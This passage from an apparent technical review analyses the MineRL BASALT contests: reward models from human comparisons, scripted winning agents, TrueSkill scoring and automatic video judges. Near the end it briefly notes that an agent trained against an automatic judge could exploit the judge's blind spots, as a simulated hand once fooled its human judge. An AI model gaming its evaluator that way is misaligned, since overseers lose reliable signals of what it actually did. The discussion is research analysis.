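Reweighting makes a rare action count for more in training, but it works only as well as the agent can recognise when to perform that action. Suppose pouring takes up one frame in 1,000 and the agent cannot tell from the images when it is due. Without weights, the agent does best by giving pouring a probability of 0.1 percent at every frame. With a weight of 100, the best probability rises to about 9 percent, and the agent will typically empty its bucket within a second of starting.

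Voggite handled some of this with hand-written rules. The team noticed that certain actions mark the start of a new stage. After pouring the water, for example, the agent should climb down and take its picture. The team programmed the agent to change its behaviour after these actions; for instance, it moves forward less often once it starts to build. Voggite scored 0.43 on the waterfall, behind only the overall winner, GoUp, which combined learned networks with scripts. The contest results can't separate the effect of Voggite's learned weights from that of its rules. Milani and colleagues based the example code in BEDD on a similar design, in which a small behavioural-cloning network learns from VPT's summaries of the images.

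### From verdicts to rewards

Comparisons could in principle supply what the demonstrations lack, since a judge can say that one waterfall is better than another. The usual way to turn such verdicts into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, of which the contest's simulated judge was a version:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

*R* is the total reward of a clip, summed over its frames. Suppose judges prefer a waterfall off a cliff to one down a cobblestone post in 8 comparisons out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so the cliff's reward must exceed the post's by log 4, or 1.39. If the post beats a puddle 6 times out of 10, its reward is higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. The cliff's reward is then 1.79 higher than the puddle's, so the model predicts that the cliff will win 86 percent of comparisons with the puddle, although nobody has compared the two.

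Only differences in reward matter here, since adding 10 to every clip's reward leaves the predictions unchanged. The formula doesn't cover ties, which researchers often count as half a win for each clip.

A reward model reaches such values through small corrections. If it gives a cliff clip a reward of 0.5 and a puddle clip 0.9, it predicts a 40 percent chance that the judge will pick the cliff. When the judge does pick the cliff, training raises the cliff's reward and lowers the puddle's, with a strength of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If the model had already predicted a 95 percent chance, the strength would have been only 0.05. The agent then trains on these rewards. The judge only chooses between whole clips, so the reward model has to learn which frames deserved the credit.

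### An accurate reward model that did not help

NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, built an agent that first learned a *Q* function from the demonstrations, with a loss that favours the demonstrator's action over the alternatives. The program was then supposed to repeatedly collect comparisons between clips, train a reward model on them, train the agent on the reward model and record new attempts.

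The team ran short of time and replaced the human judge with automatic rules. A clip from a human demonstration always ranked above a clip of the agent, which always ranked above a clip of random play. Clips from late in an attempt ranked above earlier ones, because the team assumed that most of the reward would come near the end.

The reward model learned to pick the preferred clip with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but Shah and colleagues report that training the agent on its reward did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team instead submitted the agent it had trained by imitation alone.

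The accuracy figure measures how well the model predicts the team's rules, and a model can score well even if it can't recognize a waterfall. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs compare a person with the agent, and the model gets all of these right because people move the camera more smoothly. If it picks at random on the other 40, it will get about 20 right, for an accuracy of about 80 percent.

A reward model has to distinguish between an agent's own attempts, for example by scoring an attempt in which it poured water near an edge above one in which it walked past. The team's rules ranked clips from both attempts below every human clip and above random play, and could separate them only by how late in the attempt each clip came. The reward model could therefore be accurate on most pairs but give almost no useful signal when comparing the agent's own attempts. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest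 that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but gave too little information about the task. They add that real human feedback would most likely have made the reward model more useful, but nobody tested this in that contest.

None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback. Obsidian used only the demonstrations, and NotYourRL used its automatic rules. KAIROS, the winner, relied largely on hand-written rules and on images that people had labelled in advance. The first contest on learning from human feedback therefore produced no result about live feedback, which is not surprising, since live comparisons required extra software and NotYourRL didn't find the time even to label its own clips.

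### Comparisons from people in 2022

In 2022 KAIROS dropped the approach that had won the year before and tried learning from people's comparisons. Its new algorithm, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL), starts from VPT and adds a small output layer that predicts reward. The agent plays, and people compare videos of its attempts. PIQL then uses the Bradley–Terry model to train the reward layer on their judgments.

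PIQL then trains its *Q* function with both IQ-Learn, which favours what the demonstrators did, and reinforcement learning, which favours what earned a high predicted reward. Two penalties keep the agent from changing too fast. One grows when the agent stops predicting the demonstrators' actions, and the other when its behaviour shifts too much from one round of training to the next.

KAIROS scored −0.36 on average, slightly below the baseline's −0.32. It did a little better on FindCave and the house task, and worse on the waterfall and animal pen tasks. The overall gap is too small to mean much, since the TrueSkill uncertainty for a single entry in 2021 was typically around 0.7 before rescaling. The results give no sign that comparisons helped the agent, but they do not show that comparisons harmed it.

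KABasalt, with −0.38, also finished below the baseline, but its score is even weaker evidence about comparisons. Milani and colleagues write that the team "aimed for" a reward model trained on preferences, after a first phase of imitation. The team's main contribution was making VPT work with two existing software libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, whose interfaces were incompatible with the model. Both teams won research prizes, which were awarded for interesting approaches regardless of score.

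The rules allowed PIQL only about 30 comparisons per task, each with three possible answers, while the waterfall recordings alone contain about seven million actions. All the play, comparison and training had to fit into an average of one day per task on a single graphics processor.

Comparisons also depend on what the agent can already do. If it never pours water, judges cannot compare how well it pours in different attempts, and reinforcement learning will rarely find the behaviour by chance. Baker and colleagues note that collecting one log in Minecraft takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacks half the time at random has a 1-in-2⁶⁰ chance of managing it. VPT solved that problem for logs, but many of the 2022 agents still failed to place blocks or pour water.

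BEDD later gave researchers many more comparisons. Of the 3,049 it contains, 1,914 have a winner, or between 411 and 521 per task. Judges also answered other questions about each pair, such as which waterfall was in a better location, so a team could train a separate reward model for each quality. But all the comparisons are between the same 17 players, including two expert humans who beat nearly everyone. A reward model could do well by recognising the two experts, much as NotYourRL's could have done by recognising people. Milani and colleagues suggest that the diamond shovel task may also help researchers develop reward models, because it has its own reward function.

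## BASALT agents that relied on hand-written rules

KAIROS and GoUp, the teams that won BASALT in 2021 and 2022 respectively, wrote much of their agents' behaviour by hand. They used machine learning for walking around and recognising what was on the screen, and scripts for nearly everything else.

### KAIROS: a classifier that switches between scripts

The KAIROS team first tried learned methods. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) report in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* that behavioural cloning did not produce good agents from so few recordings, and that GAIL needed more computing time than they had. The team then broke each task into steps and wrote a state machine, a program that runs one step at a time from a fixed list and switches to another when a condition is met.

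Most of the conditions came from an image classifier. The team picked twelve situations relevant to the tasks, such as being inside a cave, facing a wall, standing on a mountain above a cliff, or looking at an open area of about six by six blocks. People then labelled 81,888 frames from the official recordings, pressing a key for the situations they saw or marking the frame as "none". At one image a second, this would take about 23 hours. More than half the frames showed none of the situations, and only about 1.3 percent came from inside a cave. To compensate, the team gave each label a sampling weight of 1 minus its share of the total. Training then draws "inside cave" about twice as often as "none", although it is 42 times rarer.

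The agent also needed to know where it was, and the rules kept the game's coordinates out of reach. KAIROS estimated the position from the agent's own key presses:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v\cos\theta \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v\sin\theta$$

Here θ is the sum of all the turns the agent has made, and *v* is the distance it covers in one frame: 0.216 blocks when walking, 0.281 when sprinting and 0.356 when sprinting and jumping. This position estimate let the agent mark on a map where the classifier had recognised animals or open ground. The method fails when something blocks the agent, which the team could not reliably detect. If the agent walks against a wall for five seconds, its estimated position is wrong by 21.6 blocks.

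KAIROS used cloned networks for movement, training one for each task on the official recordings after removing every other action. This avoided the trouble that cloned networks have with rare actions, because KAIROS's networks never had to learn when to pour water or take the picture.

On the waterfall task, the agent went through these steps:

1. The cloned network walks the agent through the hills until the classifier reports that it is at the top of a mountain.
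2. A script places extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. The agent looks down, takes out the water bucket and pours.
4. It walks forward, away from the water.
5. It turns around and throws the snowball to take the picture.

In the animal pen task, once the classifier found open ground, the agent built the pen by repeating a recorded player's key presses. It then walked to the nearest animal on its map, or searched for one if it had not seen any, held out food, and used the map to lead the animals back. An error in the estimated position could send it to the wrong place when it went to find the animals or when it returned to the pen. For the house, the agent also repeated a recorded player's actions on the first open ground it found. On any task, if the classifier detected that the agent was swimming, another script took over and got it out of the water.

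### How much the learned parts contributed

The team compared its agent, which it called the hybrid, with three others. One was a behavioural clone. The "engineered" agent was the hybrid with random wandering in place of the learned walking. The last was a set of human recordings from the official data. Seven judges made 268 comparisons of videos, each time choosing which player did the task best, which was fastest and which seemed more human. These are the TrueSkill ratings for doing the task best:

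| Task | Clone | Engineered | Hybrid | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.32 | 24.29 | 25.14 | 32.90 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.16 | 23.16 | 26.53 | 24.39 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.87 | 23.56 | 26.49 | 33.89 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 19.83 | 25.81 | 23.81 | 39.05 |
| Average | 20.30 | 24.21 | 25.49 | 32.56 |

Each task rating has an uncertainty of 1.2 to 2.5 points. The hybrid's lead over the clone comes mostly from the waterfall task, where it was 11 points ahead. On FindCave, which requires little beyond walking and recognising a cave, the two were less than a point apart.

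The evidence that learned walking beat random wandering is weak. The average gap is 1.28 points, smaller than the uncertainty of either rating, and the wandering agent was rated higher on the house task. Across three questions on each of four tasks, the hybrid was rated higher in 8 of 12 cases.

The "engineered" agent also kept the classifier, with its 81,888 labels, so the experiment tested only the learned walking. Every version of the agent used the labels, so the results don't show how much they contributed. Goecks and colleagues write that both scripted agents beat the clone on all 12 measures. Their ratings support this for the hybrid, but the engineered agent scored slightly below the clone on two FindCave measures.

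The hybrid had a higher rating on the waterfall task than the human recordings. In direct comparisons, judges thought it did the task better 70 percent of the time and faster 90 percent of the time. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each pair of players met only about 11 times per task, so the 70 percent probably represents seven or eight judgments. The recordings also set a low standard. The team notes that the players were not always able or willing to do the task as described, and that they took longer to find a good spot.

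Judges also found the hybrid more human-like than the clone on every task, although the clone had learned only from people. The team attributes this to the script for getting out of water, which the clone lacked. KAIROS also won the official prize for the most human-like agent.

### GoUp: the same plan with better parts

GoUp used VPT, fine-tuned on the organisers' FindCave recordings, to move its agent. According to Milani and colleagues, the team saw that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target, and then does something there. For each target, the team labelled images from the official videos and trained a network to recognise it.

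| Target | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 |
| Animals | 4,000 |
| Flat ground | 10,000 (half with flat ground, half without) |
| Mountain tops | 1,750 (250 with a mountain top, 1,500 without) |

That makes 25,750 labels, less than a third as many as KAIROS used. Some of them also marked where the target was in the image, which the networks for caves and animals learned to predict.

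The retrospective lists the parts of the animal-pen agent but doesn't describe a full attempt, so the order of events here is partly a reconstruction. The agent starts near a village, and VPT walks it around while the flat-ground network checks the images. When the network detects a suitable spot, the state machine stops VPT and starts a script to test the spot. The script makes the agent take a few actions and compares the images before and after. The view should change as expected if the agent is on level ground, but barely change if it has walked into a bank of earth. If the ground is uneven, the agent digs or places blocks to level it. If that fails, VPT takes the agent elsewhere to search again.

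Once the agent finds a good spot, it puts up the fence. VPT then moves it around again while the animal network identifies the kind of any animal in the images and its position on the screen. A script can use the position to turn the agent towards a cow, and the kind to choose wheat over carrots. The agent has to bring back two animals of the same kind, shut them in and press Escape. Milani and colleagues do not explain how it finds its way back to the pen, which KAIROS had done with its map.

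GoUp's method for building houses was more elaborate than KAIROS's replayed recording. The team wrote separate scripts for pillars, walls and doors, and the agent worked out from the image which stage it had reached and ran the matching script. It also used the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image, to correct its angle as it built, which a replayed recording cannot do.

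### Who understood the instruction?

When the contest was announced, a reader commented under the launch post, *BASALT*, on the forum LessWrong that it was less interesting than it had first seemed, because entrants knew the tasks in advance and could write rules for them by hand. The reader could imagine solving the waterfall task without any machine learning, given a lot of work, but doubted that such a solution would carry over to harder tasks. One of the organisers replied that they had dropped a couple of candidate tasks for being too easy to script. The organiser was a bit worried about the remaining four, but was willing to say "nope, heuristics won't suffice either", unless a team put in a great deal of effort.

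KAIROS won the 2021 contest because of its performance on the waterfall task. Scripts did not solve the BASALT tasks, as the organiser had predicted. Neither KAIROS nor the other scripted winner came close to skilled human players overall, but both beat every entry that relied on learning.

The KAIROS team, rather than the agent, interpreted the task descriptions. The description asks for a "beautiful" waterfall, which the team took to mean a higher one. It also asks for a "scenic" picture, so the team had the agent walk forward and turn around. The classifier had a label for a good view of a waterfall, but it meant only that water was in view, and the published steps for the task do not use it. The stacked blocks are close to the trick that defeated the imaginary reward function for this task, but judges evidently did not mind them. The agent was carrying out the team's good guess about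 what people like and had no representation of beauty.

Other guesses left out part of the instruction. A house should match the style of its village, but an agent that replays one recording will build the same house in a desert as in the snow. The pen should stand next to a house, but KAIROS's agent builds it on any open ground it recognises. That might include a field of crops, and fencing one in could count as harming the village. The agent would not detect the mistake, because nobody had labelled farms.

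The rules also take a lot of work to extend to new tasks. If the organisers had added a fifth task, such as building a bridge, VPT could still have moved the agent around and the flat-ground network might have helped, but somebody would have had to label images of riverbanks and write rules for building the bridge. An agent that learned from demonstrations would need new recordings, which any Minecraft player can make without knowing how the agent works. The organisers, Shah and colleagues, required entries for all four tasks partly because they expected this to reward general techniques over "task-specific hard-coding", but four tasks were few enough to script one by one.

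There is still a good case for allowing scripts. The organisers reasoned that people building AI systems in the real world face no restrictions on method and know the task in advance. A company that needed one job done well might sensibly do what KAIROS did. Open rules also made the contest a fairer test of the claim behind it, that such goals are hard to write down, because entrants were free to try. The organiser on LessWrong argued that anyone who believes the claim should be able to set tasks that defeat people who can write whatever rules they like. Both winners also used human feedback, in the organisers' broad sense, when they had people label tens of thousands of images.

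Shah and colleagues are right that any method that solves a task is progress on that task, but KAIROS and GoUp put most of their knowledge of what people want into their agents by hand. Their wins are therefore poor evidence about whether an agent can learn such knowledge from feedback.

### Paying for intent separately

After the second contest, the organisers, Milani and colleagues, acknowledged that contests of this kind usually have some way to place high without meaningfully following the intent. Organisers can forbid such methods, as the Diamond contests had done, but then they have to enforce the rules and keep explaining which methods are allowed. A ban also puts people off. Kanervisto et al. (2022) warn that a high barrier to entry demoralises potential participants, which is why the 2021 Diamond contest had a second track in which teams could use any solution.

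BASALT kept a single open track and gave extra prizes for research. In 2021 the organising committee gave a creativity prize to NotYourRL, the team whose reward model had not helped its agent. In 2022 five advisers each awarded $1,000 to one team after reading descriptions of the approaches and watching videos of the agents. They could also look at the scores. Two advisers chose UniTeam, which copied the most similar recording, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. None chose GoUp. The advisers tended to favour elegant and ambitious ideas even when the scores were low.

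The organisers cite KAIROS as an example of the tension. Its PIQL agent scored poorly in 2022 but earned a research prize for following the intent of the contest. However, the prize money favoured scripts, since first place paid $7,000 and a team chosen by all five advisers would have received $5,000. Milani and colleagues say later contests could adjust the balance between the two kinds of prize. They also recommend giving entrants a wider range of starting agents, so that teams can see what kind of method the organisers want and have working code to build on.

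## How human judges ranked the agents, and the gap to human players

The research prizes went to the methods that advisers liked best, but first, second and third place depended on the judgements of people who watched videos of the agents. Each year the organisers collected thousands of these judgements and combined them into one score per team.

### From a verdict to a rating

For every match the organisers picked a task, a test world and two agents, and showed a judge the two recordings. Both agents had started from the same spot, so neither had a better cliff within reach. The judge chose one of the videos or called a draw. In 2021 eight hired contractors did this work. In 2022, as Milani and colleagues explain in BEDD, the software chose each pair so that the verdict would reduce the uncertainty in the ratings as much as possible. (*Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration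 Dataset* describes the pairs as randomly selected, but its authors entered the contest and did not run it.)

TrueSkill turned the judges' verdicts into ratings. According to the documentation of a Python package of the same name, Microsoft Research developed the system, and Xbox LIVE has used it to rank and match players. *TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, presents it as a generalisation of the Elo system used in chess. Elo keeps one number for each player, and TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain that number is, so ratings change quickly for new agents and slowly for well-tested ones.

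The system treats an agent's performance in any one video as its skill plus some luck. An agent wins only if it performs better by more than a fixed amount, the draw margin, as *TrueSkill Extensions to the core model* explains. Any smaller gap is a draw. When agent W beats agent L, their estimated skills *m* change like this:

$$m_W \leftarrow m_W + \frac{s_W^2}{c}\,v \qquad m_L \leftarrow m_L - \frac{s_L^2}{c}\,v$$

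$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + s_W^2 + s_L^2} \qquad t = \frac{m_W - m_L - \varepsilon}{c} \qquad v = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

Here *s* is the uncertainty of each rating, β is the amount of luck in a single video and ε is the draw margin. φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of *t*. Their ratio *v* measures how surprising the result was.

With the usual TrueSkill settings, two new agents each start with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, β is 4.17 and ε is 0.74. The organisers do not report their own settings. These values give a *c* of 13.18, a *t* of −0.06 and a *v* of 0.83. The winner gains 69.4 / 13.18 × 0.83, or 4.4 points, and the loser drops by as much, which leaves them at 29.4 and 20.6. A similar formula lowers both uncertainties to 7.17. If the same agent wins again, the ratings move by only 1.8 points, because they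 already favoured that agent. If the other agent wins, they move by 6.0 points and the order flips, to 26.6 against 23.4. Had the first match been a draw, both agents would have stayed at 25, but their uncertainty would have fallen to 6.46, since a draw is evidence that the two are close.

In 2021, the organisers collected thousands of comparisons from the judges, stopping when the ranking was reasonably stable. By then, the typical uncertainty of a rating was about 0.7.

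### Why the denominator has a floor

Each agent now had a separate rating for every task, and the ratings on one task could be spread much more widely than on another. A plain average would let the task with the widest spread decide the contest. Shah and colleagues therefore rescaled the ratings task by task and averaged the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

An agent's rating on the task is *x*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entries' ratings on that task. (This σ describes the spread between agents and has nothing to do with the uncertainty of any one rating.)

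Suppose three agents have ratings of 30, 25 and 20 on FindCave, and 25.1, 25.0 and 24.9 on BuildVillageHouse. The standard deviations are 5 and 0.1. If the organisers subtracted the mean and divided by σ, the agents would score 1, 0 and −1 on both tasks. A small difference in house ratings, which another day of judging might reverse, would count as much as the difference between finding caves and missing them. With the floor of 1 on σ, the house scores become 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the cave scores don't change.

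The 2021 results, after rescaling, were:

| Team | Average | Waterfall | FindCave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| mina | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.60 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
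| UEF | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| *Cloned baseline* | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| chrischongtt | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.60 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Granite | −0.41 | −0.61 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −1.12 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.76 | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.79 |

The floor on σ determined the winner. The formula gives a column a standard deviation of exactly 1 whenever σ is above 1, and only the waterfall column has that. The standard deviation is 0.55 for caves, 0.75 for pens and 0.09 for houses, so the floor applied to all three. Without it, obsidian would have won with an average of 1.28, followed by NotYourRL with 0.85, mina with 0.65 and KAIROS with 0.48. That ranking would not have been fairer, because most of mina's gain would come from the house ratings, which all lie within 0.3 points of each other, less than half the typical uncertainty of a single rating.

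KAIROS also won because of a single task. Without the waterfall task, its average falls from 0.67 to about −0.05, which again puts it fourth, behind obsidian (0.74), NotYourRL (0.69) and mina (0.30). Its scripts for placing extra blocks and pouring the water earned it 2.81 points on the waterfall, and it was close to the average entry on the other tasks. Shah and colleagues were pleased that the top three teams each did well on a different task, which they took as a sign that the tasks test different things.

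They were less sure about the order of those three teams and thought it plausible that a second round of judging would rank them differently, though they saw a large difference between the three and everyone else. The scores support their doubt about the order. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, a team's average has an uncertainty of up to about 0.35, and only 0.12 separates first place from third. The gap between third and fourth is 0.50.

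### Who the judges were

In the 2022 retrospective, Milani and colleagues report that 80 percent of the answers in the first contest were draws. They cite Shah and colleagues' retrospective for this figure, but it does not appear there. If the figure is right, only one answer in five favoured one agent over the other, which would explain why the organisers needed thousands of answers.

For 2022, the judging moved to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Workers had to have completed more than 10,000 jobs, with at least 99 percent of their work accepted by earlier clients. They also had to tick at least 65 percent of the boxes correctly on a Minecraft quiz, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player or what a bed is for.

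Each judge then had to justify the choice of winner in at least 100 characters. The organisers read these justifications and threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, for duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 comparisons from 65 workers, the most active of whom supplied about 10 percent. Milani and colleagues found that the written reasons helped substantially with filtering and recommend them for later contests.

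| Task | Comparisons | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 44% |

The organisers collected extra answers for the pen and house tasks because so many comparisons ended in draws. They write that the agents were more difficult to tell apart on these two harder tasks.

Milani and colleagues cite the lower draw rate as a point in favour of the new set-up, but they admit that the change of judges might explain it. The players also changed. The 2022 matches included two skilled humans and an agent that pressed keys at random, and judges will seldom call a draw between one of these and an ordinary entry. The software also chose the most informative pairs. The drop from 80 percent is therefore weak evidence that the agents had become easier to tell apart or that the new judges were more careful.

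The judging cost $14,849, or about $870 for each of the 17 players. The original proposal had expected about $100 per submission. Judging went over budget partly because the organisers paid $3.75 per comparison, assuming each would take 15 minutes, but the judges took about five.

### The 2022 results and the human players

The 2022 leaderboard had two human players on it, which the 2021 one did not:

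| Player | Average | Waterfall | FindCave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human 2* | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| *Human 1* | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| JustATry | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| TheRealMiners | −0.16 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.38 | −0.28 |
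| yamato.kataoka | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| corianas | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.05 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| Li_and_Ivan | −0.31 | −0.72 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| *Cloned baseline* | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| Miner007 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.07 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.57 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| *Random agent* | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.14 |

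GoUp comfortably beat every other entry but finished 1.44 points behind the weaker human player. On the rating scale, it got about 59 percent of the way from the random agent to that player, and the baseline got 29 percent. These percentages don't measure how many tasks an agent completed, because a judge can prefer one failed attempt to another. In one waterfall comparison, neither player finished the task. The judge complained that the first "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain" and preferred the second, who at least knew how to get around.

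The gap varied a lot by task. GoUp was 0.73 points behind the weaker human on the waterfall and 1.17 behind on the house. On FindCave, UniTeam's agent did best, 1.38 points behind. On the animal pen, no agent came within two points of either human. That task requires the agent to build something, find two matching animals and lead them back, and a mistake in any of these steps spoils the result.

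The two human players co-wrote the BEDD paper, so they knew especially well what the task descriptions were supposed to mean. A player who had only read the descriptions might have scored lower. KAIROS's own study used the official recordings as its human standard, which was a lower one.

Several of the published figures conflict. The text of the 2022 retrospective gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but its four scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91. A table of participation figures lists 10 teams that beat the baseline in 2021 and 11 in 2022, but the leaderboards show 7 and 8. The larger numbers match the number of teams on each leaderboard, so somebody probably counted every listed team. BEDD covers 13 teams from 2022, but the leaderboard has 11, and BEDD lists 11 test worlds per task, but the retrospective has 10. These discrepancies don't change the order of the teams.

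A more important problem is that Milani and colleagues report an increase in performance over 2021, although each score depends on the other agents in the same year's contest. KAIROS's 0.67 measures how far it stood above ten mostly weak entries. GoUp's 0.73 comes from a scale widened by including two expert humans and a random agent. The organisers would have had to put the two winners in the same matches to compare them. The 2022 agents' ability to find their way around, which came from VPT, is better evidence of progress.

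### The judges' other answers

Besides choosing a winner, the 2022 judges filled in a form about each pair. For the waterfall, they recorded whether each player had made one and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. They then chose which player had moved more efficiently, picked the better location, taken the better picture and seemed more human. The form for the house had seven such comparisons, including one on whether the building matched the style of the village. BEDD contains 27,905 of these judgements, including the overall verdicts.

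These answers showed that GoUp made waterfalls at a near-human rate but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. It also struggled on the remaining waterfall questions. On FindCave, the judges thought that GoUp's agent searched sensibly and went to places where caves were likely, though it often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect that its network for recognising caves limited its performance. The overall scores could not have revealed this possible weakness, which a team could try to fix by labelling more pictures of caves.

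No agent did better than the humans on any question. The paper also suggests checking that the judges rank the random agent low on everything except harm to the village, where doing almost nothing is an advantage.

The waterfall form wrongly described players taking the picture by throwing a snowball. That was the 2021 method, and agents in 2022 pressed Escape instead. The mistake may have done little harm, because the specific question was only about where the player was looking at the end.

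### Replacing the judges with a model

This evaluation costs nearly $15,000 a round, so few researchers can afford to repeat it each time they change an agent. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues propose automatic evaluation for quick feedback during development, with people making the final comparison. They hope others will train automatic judges on their 3,049 human verdicts.

Researchers have since tried using models that can look at images or video as judges. *Creative Agents* (2023) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, an instruction and pictures of two Minecraft buildings, told it that it was a critic with a good eye, and asked which building was better. The prompt listed what to look for, including whether the agent can make large and complex buildings, and didn't allow a draw. These criteria would be wrong for BASALT's house task, where a small hut that suits its village should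 beat a large tower that doesn't. The model's judgments would partly reflect the taste of whoever wrote the prompt, which brings back some of the difficulty of writing a reward function.

*MCU* (2023) describes a test suite for Minecraft agents with its own automatic judge. Twenty expert players assessed recordings, and the judge agreed with them 91.5 percent of the time on average across all the qualities they rated. It also did much better than MineCLIP, an earlier model trained on frames of Minecraft video. For the comparisons between pairs, the researchers filtered the recordings by the players' answers, which left 236 pairs. If the filter removed ties, it removed the cases people found hardest, and ties made up 37 percent of the verdicts in the 2022 contest.

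The most careful comparison with people is in *PlaySuite* (2026), though it uses small independent games instead of Minecraft. Six people rated how far the player had got in each of 60 recordings, on a five-level scale. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.624. Adding the AI model Qwen3.5-9B as a seventh rater lowered it only to 0.605. The model's rating was within one level of a human's 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent between two humans. For another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, the figure was 77.3 percent, so researchers can't assume that any capable model will rate recordings as well.

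Judging progress through a game is much closer to checking whether an agent entered a cave than to deciding whether a view is scenic. These studies give good reason to let a model make the first kind of judgment, but much less reason to trust it with the second. An agent trained against such a judge could also find its blind spots, as the simulated hand did with its human judge. BEDD's human judgments would be a natural way to test an automatic judge of waterfalls, but none of the three works used them.

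### The four tasks in 2026

In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, Mirror, on all four tasks, along with several 2022 entries and newer Minecraft models. They ran the agents in the 11 worlds listed in BEDD and counted successes instead of asking judges.

Mirror learns from recordings of players without data on which keys they pressed. Its planner is a large video model trained on about 2,900 hours of the VPT contractors' play and then on the BASALT demonstrations for each task. From what the agent has seen so far, it generates the next second and a half of video as a good player might see it. A second model predicts the actions that would produce that video. The agent carries them out, usually gets a different result, and learns which actions led to what it saw. It then plans again from where it ended up. If the plan shows water pouring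 out of the bucket and the agent hasn't learned to pour, the planner keeps generating the same plan until random variation in the agent's actions produces the right button press. The agent practised for five hours of game time.

Pressing Escape doesn't show up in a video, so the researchers trained the planner to generate a grey screen at the point where a player had pressed it. Choosing when to take the picture, which a cloned agent learns badly, therefore became part of predicting the video.

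The table gives the share of the 11 worlds in which each agent succeeded. GoUp's successes on the waterfall, pen and house came from its scripts.

| Task | Mirror | Mirror, also trained on key presses | UniTeam | Fine-tuned VPT | Best of four instruction-following models | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 27% | 45% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
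| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

On FindCave, the success counts rank UniTeam, GoUp and the cloned VPT agent in the same order as the judges did in 2022, which suggests that counting works for that task. Mirror is now close to the humans, though the sample is small. It succeeded in 9 of 11 worlds (82 percent), which is compatible with a true success rate between about 48 and 98 percent. UniTeam's 7 out of 11 is well inside that range.

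The waterfall result needs more caution. An agent succeeds if it pours out its water and presses Escape to end the attempt with the waterfall in view. For Mirror, running out of time also counts as pressing Escape. The test doesn't measure beauty, so it would accept water running down a grey post. A designer could write a slightly stricter reward function in an afternoon. Even by this standard, Mirror succeeded in 4 of 11 worlds, the same as GoUp's scripts.

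Ryu and colleagues also claim more than their table supports. Mirror outperforms GoUp only on FindCave, although the abstract says that it outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. They believe Mirror is the first agent to make a waterfall through learned behaviour alone, but team obsidian's unscripted agent did so in 2021, with that year's simpler controls.

No learned agent in the comparison built a pen or a house, including the four newer models, which take written instructions but had trouble following the task descriptions. GoUp's scripts built a house in 10 of 11 worlds. Ryu and colleagues do not explain what counted as a house, but the 2022 judges had rated GoUp's houses more than a point below those of both humans, so finishing a house was evidently not enough to satisfy them. BEDD's rules require human judges for any final evaluation, but Ryu and colleagues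 did not use them. They describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to human creations, but no judge has compared them with a person's.

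## IGLU's Builder: following instructions toward a structure it cannot see

IGLU's Builder had to work out the target structure from the Architect's typed messages. A program then checked the result, so the ranking, unlike BASALT's, didn't depend on judges.

### The Architect and Builder game

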